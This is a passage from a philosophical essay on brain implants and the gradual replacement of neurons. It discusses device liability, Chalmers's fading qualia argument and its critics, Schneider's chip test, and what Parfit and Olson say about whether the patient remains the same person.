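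The best argument against separate rules is that companies could exploit them. A supplier could call the memory device its licensed product when the woman falls behind with her payments, and call it her memory when a fault makes her drop a drum. Quigley and Ayihongbe worry that the law's division between persons and things will keep forcing such devices into one category or the other, and they want lawyers to rethink that division. A single classification would stop the supplier from switching between descriptions, but it would be wrong in some cases. If the device were always treated as part of her, she might lose her claim for a faulty product, and if it were always treated as a thing, the supplier might be able to switch it off.

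Lawmakers can deal with this by holding a company liable for how an implant works for as long as the company can change or disable it, however the device is described in its licence. Anyone who wants to open, alter or disable the device should need the same consent or legal authority as for a medical procedure with similar effects on the user. This consent rule would always protect a pacemaker, and would protect a prosthetic arm for as long as the user relied on it. A spare arm in her locker could remain ordinary property.

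## Whether a person survives gradual replacement

A rule that protects a device for its user's sake assumes that the user still exists. In case 5, surgeons might keep replacing parts of the woman's brain until none of its living tissue was left. If she would still be there at the end, being made of manufactured parts can't by itself deprive anyone of moral status. If she would be gone, the line between living tissue and manufactured parts could separate a person from a very good imitation of one.

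Suppose the surgeons replace her brain in 100 steps. At each step they replace one per cent of her neurons with electronic parts that send the same signals to the same neighbours at the same moments as the old neurons would have. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each step replaces about 860 million.

Asking whether she survives may mean asking whether she would behave as before, still have experiences, or still be the same person. The answers can differ. A stroke may change how a woman behaves without ending her experience or turning her into someone else. An exact copy of her, built in the next room, might behave and feel just as she does and still be another person. If the parts in the 100 steps work as described, she will work and talk exactly as she would have without them. But their description leaves open whether she feels anything and whether she is the same woman.

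The percentages can also be misleading. About 80 per cent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and Schwitzgebel (2026) notes in *AI and Consciousness* that disorders there tend to affect conscious experience much less than disorders of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Surgeons who started with the cerebellum could finish about 80 steps before touching the cortex, so it matters a great deal which neurons they have replaced by step 50.

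### The argument that experience would continue

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that her experience would last through every step. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. He begins by supposing the opposite of what he wants to show:

1. Suppose that a silicon system organised exactly like the woman's brain would have no experience.
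2. Surgeons could get from her brain to that system by small replacements that never change how the parts affect one another.
3. Along the way, her experience would have to either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly.
5. If it faded, she would at some stage be conscious but wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing, with no fault in her reasoning.
6. A conscious and rational being is very unlikely to be so wrong about her own experience.
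7. So the silicon system very probably has experience after all.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, could end all her visual experience. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature includes a jump like this, and that any place for the jump would be arbitrary.

Suppose the woman, halfway through the series, is standing in a noisy hall in front of some red drums, with a headache. If her experience has faded, the drums look pale pink to her, the noise sounds like a distant rumble and the headache is only a twinge. But her new parts do exactly what the old ones did, so she says that the drums are bright red, complains about the noise and takes a painkiller. She believes what she says, since she also forms her beliefs as she did before. Fading of this kind is odd, because when experience fades as people fall asleep,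 they also stop reacting to what is around them.

Chalmers's argument resembles the one about the heap of sand, but it doesn't assume that a small change never makes a difference. He allows that experience might fade by degrees, but argues that the intermediate stages are too strange to believe. He thinks this makes one outcome much more plausible than the others, though he accepts that unnoticed fading involves no contradiction.

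He also describes a version in which the surgeons leave a piece of the woman's own tissue beside its silicon replacement and can switch between them instantly. If the two produced different experiences, a drum might turn from red to blue and back while she stared at it, and she would notice nothing. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find this absurd. He argues that introspection could well miss a real difference in experience if the signal reaching the front of the brain is exactly the same.

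The philosopher Ned Block raises a related objection. According to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Block thinks that something is wrong with the woman halfway through replacement, because the processes by which she examines her own experience are misfiring. Chalmers thinks nothing is wrong with her, because those processes work just as they did before. The dispute is over whether working as before is enough. We have good evidence that healthy people can usually tell whether they have a headache, but all of it comes from people whose brains are made of living cells.

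Chalmers can point to some people who have gone blind but insist that they can see. They are as wrong as the woman would be, but their ability to form beliefs is damaged, whereas she remains perfectly sensible. Her mistake would therefore be unlike any we know of, which counts against fading to some extent but doesn't rule it out.

### Fading with full knowledge, and fading into vagueness

The American philosopher John Searle accepts that the patient's experience could fade, but denies that she would be mistaken about it. In a passage that Chalmers quotes from Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), doctors hold up a red object and ask the patient what she sees. She wants to shout that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say that she sees a red object, and she can't stop it. Her experience shrinks to nothing while her behaviour stays the same.

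Chalmers replies that nothing in her head could produce this horror. Her remaining neurons are doing what they would have done if she had never had the operation and were calmly looking at a red object, and Searle would hardly say that the silicon is horrified. She cannot have the new thought that she is going blind unless thoughts can change while everything that normally underlies them works as before. This reply makes Searle's story less likely than the one in which her experience fades without her noticing.

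Mogensen instead denies that experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If an experience is a pattern of activity in living brain tissue, replacing neurons with silicon preserves the pattern but changes the material it occurs in. He compares this to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no fact about whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a statue of anyone else. Similarly, halfway through the replacement of her neurons, there may be no fact about whether the woman is having her vivid experience of red drums, although she is definitely not having a paler one. She is therefore never definitely conscious while also being badly wrong about what she is experiencing.

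This depends on the order in which the surgeons work. If they replaced all the neurons that deal with vision and no others, we might expect her to lose her visual experience and keep her hearing. She would then be conscious but wrong about whether she could see, the kind of mistake Chalmers finds incredible. Mogensen avoids this by assuming that the brain activity behind an experience forms a whole, and that its parts are conscious only because they belong to it. She would then either keep both sight and hearing or lose both.

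That assumption is controversial. *AI and Consciousness* describes the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory that the right kind of processing at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself. But the theory doesn't help Chalmers much either, because it allows people to have experiences they can't report. If experience and report can separate in an ordinary brain, it is less incredible that they would separate in the woman's.

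Mogensen's answer would be little comfort to her if she needed another operation at step 50. Her anaesthetist would want to know whether it could hurt, and on this view there might be no fact about that. The answer shows that someone can reject the argument without believing that the patient would suddenly go blind or be conscious but unable to control what she says. Rejecting the argument also doesn't mean that only living tissue can support experience. *AI and Consciousness* rejects the argument from gradual replacement but argues that consciousness shouldn't require a close likeness to human biology.

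### Whether anyone could make the parts

All of this assumes that surgeons could obtain electronic parts that do everything a neuron does. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts this because neurons do much more than either fire or not fire. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads through brain tissue and affects cells without passing along any connection between them. Star-shaped cells called astrocytes help to regulate the connections between neurons. Neurons change their structure as a person learns. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals, so a neuron's upkeep is hard to separate from its part in thinking.

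An electronic part that did the same job as a neuron would have to release and detect the right chemicals, and change itself in the right ways over the years. To do all that, it might have to be very like a living cell. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, that a perfect equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate", far from the electronics that Chalmers had in mind.

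Cao says that this doesn't refute Chalmers. His principle is that two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experience, and it can be true even if only brains have a brain's organisation. Chalmers agrees that if silicon couldn't do a neuron's work, silicon systems would be irrelevant to his principle. But the limits of silicon would matter to the woman, since she can only have parts that somebody is able to make. If those parts only approximated her neurons, her experience might fade and her behaviour might change with it. The material would then matter because of what it can do, which is close to Seth's view that experience depends on the chemistry of living cells.

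Replacement parts might not have to copy neurons perfectly. Neurons die, and a glass of wine changes the chemistry of the whole brain, but people remain conscious. A replacement would have to reproduce the things a neuron does that experience depends on, and nobody knows which those are.

### Asking the patient

One could try to settle the matter by asking the woman what she notices. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed such a test, called the chip test. Doctors temporarily suppress a small region of someone's brain and have a chip take over its function. The person then examines her own experience and reports whether any of it is missing. The doctors stop if something is missing and otherwise move on to another region. If they replaced the whole brain this way and the patient never noticed a loss, Schneider would conclude that silicon can support consciousness.

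*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) explains that Schneider relies on reports made during the replacement, beginning when only one small part of the brain is artificial, because she doesn't trust what a wholly artificial brain would say about itself. She doesn't take a single failure as evidence against silicon, since the chip may be badly made. She doesn't expect a chip to match neurons in microscopic detail, but hopes it could do the same work on a larger scale.

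Udell and Schwitzgebel object that a good chip would prompt the same report whether or not it supported any experience. Suppose one region of the woman's brain normally produces the feeling of thirst. When she considers whether she is thirsty, other parts of her brain send a query to that region and receive a signal in return. A well-made chip sends back the same signal as the tissue would. She sincerely concludes that she still feels thirsty, and would do so even if the feeling had gone. Reactivating the tissue afterwards wouldn't expose the mistake, because the chip's signals would also have shaped her memory of the test.

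Chalmers had already remarked that there was no point in trying out his switch on a real person, because the person was bound to report that nothing had changed. He thought that the report would still be hard to dispute. But a report that we would get in either case can't tell us which case we are in. Suppose a researcher thinks it as likely as not that a chip preserves experience. If it does, the patient will say that nothing has changed, and if it doesn't but copies the tissue's function perfectly, she will say the same. After hearing her report, the researcher should put the probability that her experience has continued at

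(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5,

which is where he started. Now suppose that the chip is a less exact copy, and that a patient who had lost some experience would notice 30 per cent of the time. She would then report no change in the other 70 per cent, and the probability becomes

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.59.

The researcher has learned a little, but only because the chip was imperfect.

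The test can therefore convince few people. Anyone who thinks the right organisation is enough for experience doesn't need it, and anyone who distrusts the reports of a fully artificial brain has much the same reason to distrust reports from earlier in the series. Udell and Schwitzgebel see a more modest use for the test, which is to check that a chip reproduces the brain's workings at the scale a given theory considers important. That check would be worthwhile because the woman's surgeons would have an excellent reason to stop if she said that everything had gone grey, although a report that all is well would be less reassuring.

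External measurements have similar limits. *AI and Consciousness* describes a method in which researchers disturb the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the response through the scalp. The response is generally more complex when people are awake or dreaming than when they are in a coma. The surgeons could repeat the measurement after each step, but electronic parts might give a different reading just because they produce weaker electric fields than neurons. If engineers corrected for that, the reading might stay normal because the parts still interacted in the same way, and Chalmers and his critics already agree that they would.

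### What present implants show

Nobody has carried out even one of the 100 steps. Today's implants record from living tissue or stimulate it, and leave the cortex in place. A cochlear implant, for example, does the work of damaged cells in the ear by stimulating the auditory nerve. Many users say voices sounded mechanical at first and more natural after some months. The brain can evidently learn to hear through artificial signals, but hearing may still depend entirely on the living tissue that receives them.

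In 2018, American researchers reported the experiment that comes closest to the memory device in case 5. Their patients already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, because doctors were investigating their epilepsy. A program used the activity in one part of the hippocampus to calculate what the next part should do, then stimulated that part accordingly. The patients' performance on memory tests improved by roughly 35 per cent. The program did some of the calculating that brain tissue normally does, but the tissue was still there, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it.

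Engineers have built artificial neurons too. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* mentions a 1991 circuit that responded to a current with the same pattern of spikes as a cortical neuron, and a 2020 device that formed a working connection with living cells that use dopamine. Santora (2020), in *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits*, reports on a silicon chip a quarter the size of a postage stamp that behaves much like a live neuron. These devices are some evidence against Cao's doubts, but matching a neuron's spikes does not reproduce the gases, the astrocytes or the slow changes of learning, and the devices are no evidence about whether a chip could support experience.

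The body constantly replaces the molecules in its brain cells, and people survive this without noticing. Survival therefore doesn't require keeping the same matter. But the body replaces each molecule with another of the same kind, so this doesn't show that someone could survive a change from living cells to silicon.

A brain implant can change a person without replacing any part of her. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with electrodes that send pulses deep into the brain, and a few patients become so impulsive or elated that their families say they are no longer themselves. The families may mean that much of what they cared about in the patient has gone, which can happen by degrees. They don't usually mean that she has died and someone else has taken her place.

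### Whether she would be the same person

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that degrees of this kind matter more than whether someone is, strictly, the same person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he describes a case much like the 100 steps. A patient's brain cells all have a fatal defect, and a surgeon can replace them with healthy copies in two ways. He can replace a hundredth of the brain in each of a hundred operations, or he can remove all the cells and then put in all the copies. Many people would expect to survive the first method but not the second. Parfit points out that the patient ends up with the same brain either way. The only difference is that in the gradual method the new parts spend some time connected to the old ones, and he found it hard to believe that life or death could depend on that.

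Parfit's surgeon used living cells and left the patient's mind unchanged. To test whether there is always a fact about who someone is, Parfit also imagined the "combined spectrum", a range of possible operations that change mind and body together. At one end, surgeons do nothing to him. At the other, they destroy him and make a replica of the film star Greta Garbo from new matter. In between, they replace some proportion of his cells so that the person who wakes up has a corresponding mixture of his features and hers.

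The person at the near end of the range is obviously Parfit, and the person at the far end is someone else. If there were always a fact about whether he had survived, then at some point in the range replacing a few more cells would make the difference between his living and dying, and nothing could show us where that point was. Parfit concluded that in the middle of the range there may be no definite fact about whether he survives. In that case, we could know everything about the resulting person's cells, memories and character, and whether that person was still Parfit would only be a matter of how we chose to describe them.

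He thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as remembering what one did, carrying out what one intended and keeping one's character. There can be more or fewer of these connections. Suppose the woman's new parts carried a retired crane driver's memories and habits, and each step replaced one per cent of hers with his. After 30 steps, 70 per cent of hers would remain, and she would have strong reasons to care what happened to the person who woke up. After 90 steps, she would have far fewer reasons to care.

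If surgeons gradually replaced a woman, one step a day, whoever woke up each morning would share nearly everything with the person who had gone to bed. After just over three months, an unbroken chain would link her to someone with none of her memories. Parfit called such a chain psychological continuity, but he considered direct connections more important. A court would still need a yes or no on whether she had survived before paying out her pension, and it could set a threshold, as regulators do with other vague boundaries.

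The original 100 steps are a much easier case for Parfit, because they don't change the woman's memories, plans or character. If her experience also continues, then everything he thinks matters has survived, even if someone prefers not to call the result the same person.

The animalist answer is different because Olson ties the woman's survival to her living brainstem. The brain has fewer than a billion neurons outside the cortex and the cerebellum, so the surgeons could replace every neuron in the brainstem in a single step. Olson would say that this step ended her existence and that she could survive the other 99. For Parfit it would be one of the less important steps, since the brainstem holds few of her memories and little of her character.

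Their disagreement only partly affects how others should treat whoever wakes up. Olson accepts that people can have reasons to care about someone as they cared about a person who no longer exists. If the woman ceased to exist when the surgeons replaced her brainstem, her husband might be a widower and her employer might need a new contract. But if Chalmers is right about experience, whoever woke up after the last step could still feel pain, and hurting her would be wrong even if she were a different person with the original woman's memories.
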